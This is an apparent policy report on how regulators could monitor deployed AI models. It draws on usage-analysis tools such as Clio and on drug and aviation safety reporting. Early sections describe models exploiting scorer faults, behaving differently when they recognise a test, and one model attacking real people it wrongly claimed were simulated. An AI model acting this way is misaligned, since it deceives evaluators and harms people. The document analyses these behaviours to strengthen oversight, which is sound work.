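Success can also be ambiguous, because a model may earn points by exploiting a fault in the scoring software instead of doing the task. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model succeeds honestly in 50, fails in 30 and exploits the scorer in 20. Its success rate is 70% if the exploits count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 62.5% if the evaluator excludes them. An evaluator could count them as successes because finding the fault took skill, count them as failures because that was not the skill being tested, or exclude them because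 the model might have completed the task honestly if it had not found the fault. An evaluator who publishes only one of the three figures makes a policy decision for the regulator. The 20 exploits should also be reported separately, because they are evidence of how the model behaves when a loophole is available.

### When a model recognises a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that the people it is interacting with are not real. More runs solve neither problem, because 3,000 clean runs of a recognisable test show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

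*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this after the July incident, using simulated copies of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less prominent behaviour.

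Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer could argue that an attack on people the model believes to be imaginary doesn't show how it would treat real people. That argument would have some force if the belief were well founded and guided the model's actions. But here the justifications were poor, the model often attacked even where its own answers acknowledged the harm, and in July the targets were in fact real.

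A model may behave well in a test only because it has recognised that it is being tested. An authority should therefore give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one, make its simulated environments as realistic as it safely can, and compare the results with records of how the same version behaves with ordinary users.

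## Data on how deployed models are used

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. According to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), its staff had tested the model for the dangers they could think of. After the release, they looked for dangers they had missed by analysing a large sample of users' conversations in which Claude was operating a computer. They then refined their safeguards and acted against accounts that had broken the rules.

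An authority with this kind of data could see who uses a model and for what, which tools and permissions the model has while it works, and how often its safeguards intervene. Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could start requesting and give a drawback of each.

| Figure | Use to an authority | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Total volume of use | Shows which applications are growing | Coarse, and a survey might be enough |
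| Volume by industry code | Shows heavy reliance on a model in critical sectors | Reveals gaps in the market to competitors |
| Volume by region | Allows comparison with local economic results | Reveals gaps in the market to competitors |
| Minutes of downtime per month | Shows how often dependent organisations lose the service | Customers already press hosts to keep it low |
| Purpose of requests, such as CV screening or therapy | Shows which uses to examine first | Commercially sensitive |

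*Monitoring Frontier AI* also suggests asking how far applications let a model use tools such as a web browser, since this indicates how much the model could do on its own.

Usage data can also reveal a change after an update that a smaller test would miss. Suppose a filter for hacking requests flags 2,000 of a million conversations in the week before an update and 2,300 of a million in the week after. The standard error of the difference is √(2,000 + 2,300), or about 66, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 130. The rise of 300 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it may come from a change in the users rather than the model, because a new version attracts new customers. To separate the two, the developer could randomly assign half its users to each version in the same week.

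### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

The best-documented tool for studying how deployed models are used is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It uses language models instead of people to read conversations.

A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details. A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into k groups. It starts with k centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

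Clio then discards every group that has too few conversations or too few accounts. A larger model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues count information about a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private, as well as information about individuals. Analysts see a map of the remaining groups, which they can colour by language, conversation length or the share of requests that Claude refused.

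To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a billion would cost about $490,000, which is not a major obstacle for a large developer.

### What the summaries leave out

The description of a group of conversations covers their topic, but not what users intended or did afterwards. A user can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests to several companies' models, so that no company's data contain the whole project.

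Clio is also poor at finding rare misuse, partly because of its privacy protections. If one conversation in a million is malicious, a sample of a million will contain about one, and Clio will discard it unless it is similar enough to harmless conversations to be grouped with them. With a minimum group size of 50, Clio would need about 50 million conversations before the malicious ones could form a separate group, even if they were all alike. Tamkin and colleagues therefore warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

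Anthropic's safety team uses the tool with the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check switched off, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In this way the team found a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, so a filter that judged them one at a time would have missed the network. An authority that received only the publishable summaries would probably have missed it too.

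The team has also used Clio to check its filters. A Claude model rated how worrying each conversation was, and the team compared the average rating of each group with the share of its conversations that the filters had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the filters had often flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the comparison treats the Claude model's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the filters share.

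Researchers and Anthropic disagree about how well the publishable version protects privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public collection. By adding their own conversations, they got the system to reveal a target's illness in its summaries. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they succeeded in up to 65% of cases. The success rate fell when the system analysed more conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk but questioned how feasible the attack would be. In August 2026 it reported that outside testers had failed to identify any user in data it had shared with researchers. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations. Their objection matters for regulators because anyone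 who knows when an official study will take place has a better chance of planting conversations in it.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. In its strictest form, a system satisfies it if, for every possible output,

P(output with a record) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. With ε = 0.1, including one person's record can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely, so an observer learns very little about that person. The system achieves this by adding random noise. For a simple count, the noise is typically about 1/ε, or 10 in this case, which hardly affects a group of 40,000 but makes a count of five meaningless. *Urania* (2025) describes a way to summarise chatbot requests with a guarantee of this kind, using keywords and noisy counts. Such a method suits statistics for publication. It cannot help an authority find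 a handful of dangerous users, because it exists to hide the contribution of any single record.

### Why published figures don't add up

Developers publish little about how their models are used, and most of what they publish describes consumers. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, found that companies watch for breaches of their rules but seldom share summaries of what they find. Their paper named Anthropic's reports as an early example to build on. These reports include the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses Clio to study the economic tasks people do with Claude. One analysis covered more than four million conversations.

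Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a spring 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. Stanford and Oxford each received an analysis of about 250,000 chat conversations, and METR received one of about 250,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent. All the data came from individual subscribers and free users in April and May. Anthropic excluded business accounts and all use through its programming interface, which other firms use to build Claude into their products. A regulator would therefore learn little from the pilot about how Claude is used in hospitals or banks.

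Several companies also publish threat reports describing misuse they have detected and accounts they have closed. These reports are useful for learning about methods of attack, but they rarely include the number of conversations searched or an estimate of how much misuse was missed, so their counts cannot show whether misuse is rising or falling.

The share of usage attributed to an activity can depend heavily on whether it is measured in conversations or in tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Suppose a company handles 900 chats of 1,000 tokens each and 100 programming sessions of 50,000 tokens each. Programming makes up 10% of its conversations but about 85% of its tokens. If two developers both had this pattern of usage, and one published the share of conversations while the other published the share of tokens, readers would wrongly conclude that their customers were quite different.

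The choice of users matters as much. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's data with two public collections of chatbot conversations. Programming was common in all three, but one public collection had many requests for image-generator prompts, and the other had many conversations from people testing the models. Clio also creates new categories from each sample, so a topic may move between groups from one run to the next. A regulator would need to fix the unit, population, period and list of categories before comparing two companies or following one over time.

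### What the Code requires after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice, as published in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires signatories to monitor a model after release to learn whether its risk could become unacceptable and whether they need to update their report to the AI Office. They must also make their best efforts to collect information to forecast when they will reach the next risk tier. If they offer products based on their own model, they must monitor it there too.

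The measure lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. Developers must take the list into account but may choose other methods, and the measure sets no frequency, unit or format. A company that reads forum posts and one that analyses every conversation could both claim to comply.

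The Code requires developers to give an adequate number of outside testers free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an established reference model. Developers may not normally delay publication of the testers' findings by more than 30 business days. This access lets outsiders experiment on a model but doesn't show them how other people use it.

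At the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office showed signatories how companies could analyse usage to support monitoring after release and add to their risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The office explained that information about real use can complement the tests done before release. The commitment to monitor had already been in Measure 3.5 for a year, and the summaries of the meeting do not mention any required method or figure, so Digital Magazin overstated the news by treating it as a new obligation. The office may have been more precise at the meeting itself, since the Taskforce publishes only high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose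 AI Rules* explains.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Developers risk fines if their answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the office asked every recipient for the same figures, calculated in the same way, it could use the replies as a first draft of a regular report.

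### Three ways to give a regulator the data

The simplest arrangement is a regular report, like the one American banks file every quarter. Developers and hosts would count conversations, tool use and safeguard interventions by sector, and send the regulator the totals. In Britain, the Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the Office for National Statistics demand data from businesses through binding surveys, an approach that Stein and colleagues recommend. Totals contain little that an intruder could misuse, and they cost little to produce once the terms are defined. However, the regulator sees only what it thought to ask for in advance, and must rely on the company's own counts.

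The second arrangement keeps the conversations on the developer's servers and lets the regulator submit questions to be run on them, much as the FDA's Sentinel system does with health records. In Anthropic's pilot, for example, outside researchers wrote questions, tested them on a public collection of conversations and revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the revised questions, and the company ran them on its own data. Analysing 250,000 conversations would cost about $122 at the 2024 price of a Clio run, so most of the expense is the staff who prepare and review the questions.

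A regulator would need to change this procedure in two ways. First, the company should not be able to reject questions, as Anthropic's lawyers could. That veto is reasonable when a company is doing researchers a favour, but not when an authority is investigating it. Second, the regulator would have to check the tool itself, since the developer owns both the data and the models that summarise them. The regulator could secretly add a known number of harmless test conversations on an unusual topic and see whether the results include them.

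Answers that are harmless separately can expose a person when combined. If one question covers all 501 users in a small town and another covers the same users except one, the difference between the answers describes that user. Under differential privacy, each answer has a value ε that limits how much it can reveal about any one person, and these values add up over repeated questions. Fifty questions at ε = 0.1 could reach a total of 5. One person's data could then change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148, so little of the guarantee would remain. The regulator should therefore have a fixed annual limit on total ε and use it for questions that it cannot answer by other means.

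In the third arrangement, officials read the logs themselves. Only this arrangement lets them see the exact wording of a request, what the model did next and how the company reacted. It is also the most intrusive, and Stein and Dunlop's objection that state scanning of chats limits political freedom applies fully to it. If the authority keeps its own copy of the logs, intruders have a second place to steal them from.

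A similar arrangement already exists without state involvement. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, though Anthropic can have customer data and some other details removed. The arrangement shows that such access is practical, but because it is voluntary, it doesn't show that every developer would accept it.

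| | Periodic statistics | Questions on the developer's servers | Direct access to logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low risk if small groups are left out | Risk grows with each question | Officials can read conversations |
| Security | Little worth stealing | Logs stay where they are | More people, and perhaps a second copy, to protect |
| Main cost | Agreeing on definitions | Expert staff on both sides | Secure facilities, legal control and reviewers |
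| Best use | Trends and shared dependence | New questions about common uses | Single serious cases |

An authority should start with the statistics, because every other method depends on the same definitions. It should reserve direct access to conversations for named cases, each with a written reason and an independent check. Reading every conversation would be impossible anyway, since a billion of them, at one minute each, would take about 17 million hours, or a year's work for more than 10,000 people.

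### A thousand cases among a million alarms

Automated detectors can read that many conversations, but they make mistakes, and at this scale even a small error rate is a serious problem. Suppose one conversation in a million is malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). In a billion conversations, the results would be:

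| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 990 | 999,999 |
| No alarm | 10 | 998,999,001 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |

The detector raises about one million alarms, and only 990 of them are true. The share of true alarms is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of conversations that are malicious. Here it comes to about 0.1%, or one true alarm in every 1,011. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the whole set takes about 83,000 hours, which is a year's work for some 52 people.

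A more sensitive detector would hardly help, since even perfect sensitivity would catch only ten more cases. For half the alarms to be true, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate a thousandfold, to about one in a million. The same detector works well for common behaviour. If it looked for something that occurs in one conversation in a hundred, 91% of its alarms would be true. Usage analysis is therefore much better for tracking how many people use a model for therapy than for finding the few who want to build a weapon.

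A second check can reduce the number of alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 980 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. But two detectors tend to make mistakes on the same conversations, such as those about a security student's homework. If the second check cleared only 90% of the false alarms, 100,000 would remain.

Investigators can also examine accounts instead of individual conversations. Suppose every account has 20 conversations, the 1,000 malicious ones come from 50 accounts that do nothing else, and investigators examine any account with at least three alarms. If false alarms were random, they would find nearly all 50 malicious accounts and about 56 innocent ones among 50 million. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts, because someone who plays Dungeons & Dragons every week may set off the filter each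 time. The method still makes it more likely that what investigators examine is malicious, which is a good reason for developers to keep records linking each account's conversations for a limited period.

A law that required developers to report every alarm would therefore overwhelm an authority with reports. Nearly all of them would be about innocent people, and the state would then hold those people's conversations. The total number of alarms would also be a bad indicator of malicious use, because a doubling of malicious use would add only 990 alarms, while an update that raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.12% would add 200,000.

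Correcting the total for false alarms does not work either. If a is the share of conversations that set off an alarm, the standard estimate of the malicious share is:

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the developer knows its false-alarm rate only to within 1%, so the true rate is between 0.099% and 0.101%. The estimate could then be anywhere from below zero to eleven times the correct figure. Randomly sampling conversations without alarms would not help find the missed cases, because only ten of those 999 million conversations are missed cases.

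A workable rule would require developers to report each serious case individually once a trained reviewer has confirmed it. Developers would also regularly report the number of conversations scanned, alarms raised, alarms reviewed and cases confirmed, along with the detection rate for planted test conversations. With these figures, an authority could notice if a company was confirming fewer cases only because it had stopped reviewing alarms. The authority should publish the number of confirmed cases as a minimum, because the true number could still be higher.

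### Where the logs run out

All of this depends on someone having logs and being able to search them. When people run open-weight models on rented servers, the hosts have some logs. Authorities could require large cloud companies to report the volume of use for each model they offer, which would at least show which open-weight models are used most. Use is harder to measure when a customer rents a bare server and installs a model on it, because the host may know only that its chips are in use.

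Evidence of how people use models on private machines is indirect. Developers and authorities can count downloads, search software repositories and forums, and look for signs of a model in captured malware. Download counts measure use poorly, since a single copy may serve a whole company or never run at all. Watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text or images as made by a particular model, could help trace outputs, but someone who controls the model can often switch them off.

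Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues excluded such customers even when using Clio for safety work. These customers may well include hospitals and banks, whose use a regulator would most like to understand. The developer's servers still process each request, so a filter could check it at that moment and keep only a tally, such as the number of requests from hospitals or the number of refusals. This would give the authority its periodic statistics without any stored text. The authority could not ask new questions about past use, so the tallies would have to be right from the start.

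Agents leave two sets of records that are hard to connect. The developer's log shows that an agent visited a website, while the website's log shows only a visitor from a cloud provider's address. If the visitor tries 300 passwords, the website's owner does not know which developer to contact. Stein and colleagues recommend that agents carry identifiers showing that they are agents and which developer is responsible for them. The Code mentions this kind of identification only as an example of a safeguard developers might choose.

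An identifier needs a cryptographic signature, because otherwise any agent could use another company's name. Even with that safeguard, a criminal's agent would not carry an identifier. Identifiers would mainly help when a law-abiding company's agent goes wrong, which is the case the indicator sheet for unauthorised access is meant to measure. They would also let website owners decide how to treat visitors without one.

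Use inside the developer's own company is technically the easiest to monitor. The company has complete logs and no outside customers whose privacy it must protect, though its employees have some claim to privacy and the logs are full of trade secrets. The obstacle is legal, because the Code doesn't require monitoring of use until a model goes on the market. Until then, the developer also doesn't have to tell the AI Office how it has used the model, including in building and testing other models. Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring the same periodic statistics for internal use, starting with the hours that agents work and the permissions they have.

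## How medicine and aviation regulators learn of harm

A developer may learn from its logs that someone asked a model about chest pain, but not whether that person followed the answer and ended up in hospital. Drug companies and aircraft builders have the same problem once their products are in use, and their regulators have spent decades building ways to learn of harm.

Tests before approval can't reveal every harm. By the rule of three, a trial in which 3,000 patients take a drug without a case of liver failure is still consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 could suffer liver failure. Trials also leave out many kinds of patients who will later take the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, notes in guidance for its staff (FDA 2024) that trials have historically excluded pregnant women and that data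 on older patients are typically limited at approval.

### Two million reports a year

The FDA's oldest tool is the spontaneous report, in which a patient, doctor or drug company describes a harm that followed the use of a medicine. De, an FDA official, explains in the slides *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)* that health professionals report voluntarily but manufacturers must forward the reports they receive. By March 2022 the database held more than 24 million reports going back to 1969 and was growing by over two million a year.

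The FDA codes reports in the terms of the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same kind of event. In March 2026 the agency began moving these reports onto a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the launch did not change what companies have to submit.

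During a new drug's first three years on the market, FDA reviewers generally screen incoming reports every week. Later they concentrate on events of particular interest and run a statistical search of the drug's whole record at least once a year. Under a more rigid rule that Congress imposed from 2007, the FDA had to summarize the reports on each drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. The agency found that these summaries largely repeated its existing work, and many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users. Congress eventually dropped the requirement. Legislators who want regular summaries from an AI regulator should check that the summaries would contain something its staff did not already know.

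### A ratio for picking out unusual drugs

Nobody can read two million reports a year and remember which combinations of drug and illness are unusual, so regulators use a statistic called the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* defines the PRR as the ratio of an event's share of the reports for one drug to its share of the reports for all other drugs.

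Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a new drug:

| | Liver injury | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 (a) | 980 (b) | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 (c) | 98,800 (d) | 99,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 1,000) / (200 / 99,000) = 9.9

Liver injury makes up 2% of the reports for the new drug but about 0.2% of the reports for other drugs, so its share is almost ten times as high for the new drug.

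Very small counts can produce high ratios by chance, so analysts usually add other conditions. *Risk of drug-induced angioedema*, a study of FDA reports on a type of swelling, required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. In the example, liver injury accounts for 220 of all 100,000 reports, so one would expect 2.2 among the new drug's 1,000. The actual count is 20, which gives a chi-squared value of about 146, so the drug meets all three conditions.

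Britain's medicines regulator uses the PRR, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*, while the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre uses a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio. That ratio is (a × d) / (b × c), or 10.1 here. The choice of formula matters less than the choice of threshold. FDA guidance suggests considering a lower threshold for serious events and for drugs whose risks are less well known, which means accepting more false alarms where a missed signal would do more harm.

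### Why a high ratio is not proof

The FDA defines a signal as information that suggests a possible new causal link and is convincing enough to justify checking. It treats the results of statistical searches as hypotheses. A PRR of 9.9 could mean that the drug damages the liver, or that doctors prescribe it to people whose livers are already failing.

Publicity can raise the PRR even when the drug is no more dangerous than before. De lists media attention and class-action lawsuits among the factors that affect reporting. If a newspaper story prompts patients to report 60 cases of liver injury instead of 20, and the drug's other reports don't change, the PRR rises to (60 / 1,040) / (200 / 99,000), or about 29.

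Publicity about a different drug can also hide a signal. If lawyers for that drug's users send in 800 reports of liver injury, the comparison group then has 1,000 liver injury reports out of 99,800. The new drug's PRR falls to just under 2, so it no longer meets the usual threshold, even though nothing has changed for its patients. For this reason, FDA guidance warns that a normal ratio does not rule out a problem.

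Underreporting distorts the PRR only when it is uneven. If people report only half of all events, whatever the drug, every number in the table halves and the PRR is still 9.9. The PRR can change if doctors watch a new drug closely but stop reporting the familiar side effects of old ones. The FDA describes medication errors, such as giving the wrong dose, as notably underreported.

The FDA acknowledges that its database also contains many duplicate reports. A patient, a doctor and a company could all report the same case, and unless someone noticed, that one case would be enough to meet the minimum of three reports.

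Even if every case were reported accurately, a regulator could not calculate a patient's risk from the reports alone. The 20 cases of liver injury could have occurred among 20,000 users of the drug or among two million, and spontaneous reports don't show how many people took it.

### The harm that doctors did not suspect

The painkiller Vioxx had been on sale in the United States since 1999 when its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial found that long-term users had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients taking a placebo. In 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

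Spontaneous reporting works best for rare and striking events, such as a patient's skin blistering days after a first dose. But heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect that a painkiller caused it.

A large harm can escape notice, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100,000 older patients take a painkiller for a year, and the drug doubles the number who have a heart attack from 1,000 to 2,000. Doctors report one in 200 of these heart attacks as a possible side effect, which produces 10 reports. If the drug has 4,000 reports in all, heart attacks make up 0.25% of them. If heart attacks make up 0.5% of reports for other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 0.5, which makes the painkiller look safer for the heart than the average drug even though it caused 1,000 heart attacks.

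Insurance records would show this harm because the hospital sends a bill whether or not anyone suspects the drug. An analyst could compare these patients with 100,000 similar people taking another painkiller. The first group would have about 2,000 heart attacks and the second about 1,000. Chance would rarely change that difference of about 1,000 by more than about 110.

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that could make such comparisons. The law required data on 100 million patients, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023). The agency launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008.

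### Sending the question to the data

Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how the FDA's Sentinel System uses the nation's health records without collecting them in one place. Insurers and other data partners convert their records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. When the FDA has a question, the operations centre writes a program to answer it and sends the same program to each partner. The partners run it and return summary results, which the centre combines into a report for the FDA.

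If three insurers report 12 cases of internal bleeding in 10,000 patient-years, 30 in 20,000 and 3 in 5,000, the FDA can calculate a rate of about 1.3 per 1,000 patient-years without seeing any patient's record. The insurers also don't have to share their records with competitors.

By April 2024 the network covered 128.7 million currently enrolled people and had accumulated more than 1.3 billion person-years of data. People who take a drug tend to be sicker than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would be unfair even with this much data. Desai, Matheny and colleagues (2021), in *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system*, note that typical Sentinel studies therefore compare people who have just started one drug with people who have just started another. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, for example, compared blood thinners using data from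 four national insurers and one state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

The FDA often uses the two systems together. In one case, it found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. Beta-blockers are heart medicines that doctors also use to treat certain birthmarks. Because one case was not enough to establish a risk, the agency used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers, for what conditions, and how often their blood sugar fell too low. It then approved a warning on the drugs' labels based on these figures and other evidence.

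### What Sentinel has and has not answered

Maro, Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the first six years (2016 to 2021) of Sentinel's core system, which relies mainly on insurance claims. The FDA used the system to evaluate 133 safety concerns in that period. The agency had reached a regulatory decision on 54, and the rest were still in progress. It had considered 330 concerns in all but judged the system insufficient for 197 (60%), according to a Sentinel System (2024) presentation.

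The main reason was a lack of clinical detail. An insurance claim shows that a patient had a scan but usually not what the scan found. Desai and colleagues add that claims may lack other facts that affect a patient's risk, so analysts can't always separate a drug's effect from that of, say, smoking. A pharmacy bill also doesn't prove that the patient took the drug.

Doctors' notes contain much of the missing detail, and in 2019 Congress told the FDA to add electronic health records for at least 10 million people. Sentinel has since linked claims and health records for more than 20 million. The link is necessary because a hospital's records usually omit treatment patients receive elsewhere, while the insurer receives bills from every provider. For an AI regulator, counts of requests by sector are like insurance claims, and conversation logs are like doctors' notes.

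From 2022 to 2024, Sentinel carried out 86 studies. The operations centre links them to one product withdrawal, four label changes and five reviews of applications for approval. In 17 studies, the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. These findings may be the most useful, because spontaneous reports can rarely dispel the suspicions they raise. In 2025 the agency ended a safety programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, after a review that included Sentinel data on whether patients were getting the required blood tests. These figures come from the organisation that runs Sentinel, writing with the FDA. They show how often the FDA used the results but don't measure how many patients avoided harm.

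Sentinel has been less successful at finding problems nobody had suspected. Since 2022, the FDA has routinely searched its data for unexpected harms from widely used new drugs. The results have mostly matched what the trials had found. Two analyses produced statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after an initial look. There may have been few such harms left to find, but this record suggests that a large database is better for checking suspicions than for raising them, so regulators still need reports from people who have noticed something odd.

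American law also lets the FDA order a company to study a suspected serious risk after approval, but only if the agency first determines that spontaneous reports and Sentinel cannot answer the question. An AI authority could adopt the same rule and require evidence from the developer when its own data fall short.

### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation's best-known reporting system began after a safety warning reached only one airline. A United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly and narrowly missed a ridge in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. About six weeks later, on 1 December 1974, a TWA crew made the same mistake and their airliner hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

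The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and offered some protection to those who reported. But pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the programme moved to NASA, which knows aviation well from its research but has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received roughly two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

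A reporter gives a name and telephone number so that NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, can call with questions. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date. The reporter can later use this slip to prove that the report exists. NASA keeps no record of who sent it. The analysts alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and publish the anonymised reports in a searchable database.

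Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, the pilot had no violation in the previous five years, and the pilot sent the report within ten days. Reports of crimes and accidents are not confidential, and NASA refers them to the responsible authorities with the reporter's name attached.

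This arrangement gives pilots who fear punishment a reason to report. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude and suspects that a controller noticed has ten days to obtain protection by filing a report. The arrangement also skews the database towards mistakes that could lead to a penalty. If reports of altitude errors rise from 100 to 150 a month, pilots may be making more errors, or controllers may have a new device that catches more of them. NASA warns users not to estimate how common a problem is from the number of reports.

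The reports do provide explanations. A pilot can describe mishearing a number because two flights had similar call signs, or programming the wrong route at the end of a fourteen-hour day. The aircraft's instruments would not record either cause.

### What flight recorders add

Every airliner records speed, altitude, engine power and hundreds of other values throughout the flight. Accident investigators use these data after a crash. In flight-data monitoring, the airline also downloads them after ordinary flights, and software looks for moments when a value went outside set limits. International standards require this monitoring for larger airliners, but in the United States it is voluntary, and the FAA promises not to use the data to punish anyone except for criminal or deliberate acts.

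An airline might decide that by 1,000 feet above the runway, an aircraft should have its wheels down and not be flying too fast or descending too steeply. Suppose 3% of its landings in a year break this rule (900 of 30,000), but 12% do at one airport. Most of those crews landed safely and didn't think about it again, so few would have reported it to NASA. Because the airline records every flight, it also knows the total number of landings, which is needed to calculate these rates and which a reporting system lacks.

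The recorder does not show why the crews came in too fast, so the airline has to ask them. Usually only a designated gatekeeper, often a member of the pilots' union, can match a flight to its crew. The software also detects only what it has been programmed to detect. For example, it may not flag a crew that lines up with the wrong runway at the correct speed and angle.

| | Confidential reports | Flight-data monitoring |
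|---|---|---|
| Best at finding | Confusion, fatigue, misleading charts, new kinds of hazard | Small departures from normal flying that crews overlook or don't report |
| Misses | Anything nobody notices or wants to write down | Causes, conversations and hazards for which nobody has set a limit |
| Can it give a rate? | No | Yes, for the flights it covers |

AI developers could use both methods. Logs of agents' work resemble flight data because they cover every session, including those in which nothing went wrong. Developers would rely on reports from engineers and users to learn of hazards that nobody had written a detector for.

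### Pooling data between airlines

A single airline may have too few flights to notice a problem. Suppose twelve airlines each make 200 landings a month at the same airport, where about 0.5% of landings are normally too fast, so each airline averages one fast landing a month. If every airline has two in one month, none has much reason to worry, because chance alone would give an airline two or more in about a quarter of months. Together, though, they have 24 fast landings instead of the usual 12, and a total that high would occur by chance less than once in 500 months. Pooling the data also helps identify the cause. If only one airline's rate had doubled, its training might be at fault, but a doubling at all twelve is more likely to come from something they share, such as the approach route.

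The FAA started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme in 2007. Airlines voluntarily contribute flight data and employee reports, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combines them with other sources such as radar tracks and weather records. The participants agreed that nobody would use the data for enforcement, and shared results do not identify individual airlines. An airline can compare its rate of a given safety problem with the average for all participants, but not with a named rival's. The FAA can therefore learn from ASIAS that a landing approach is dangerous, but not which airline flies it worst.

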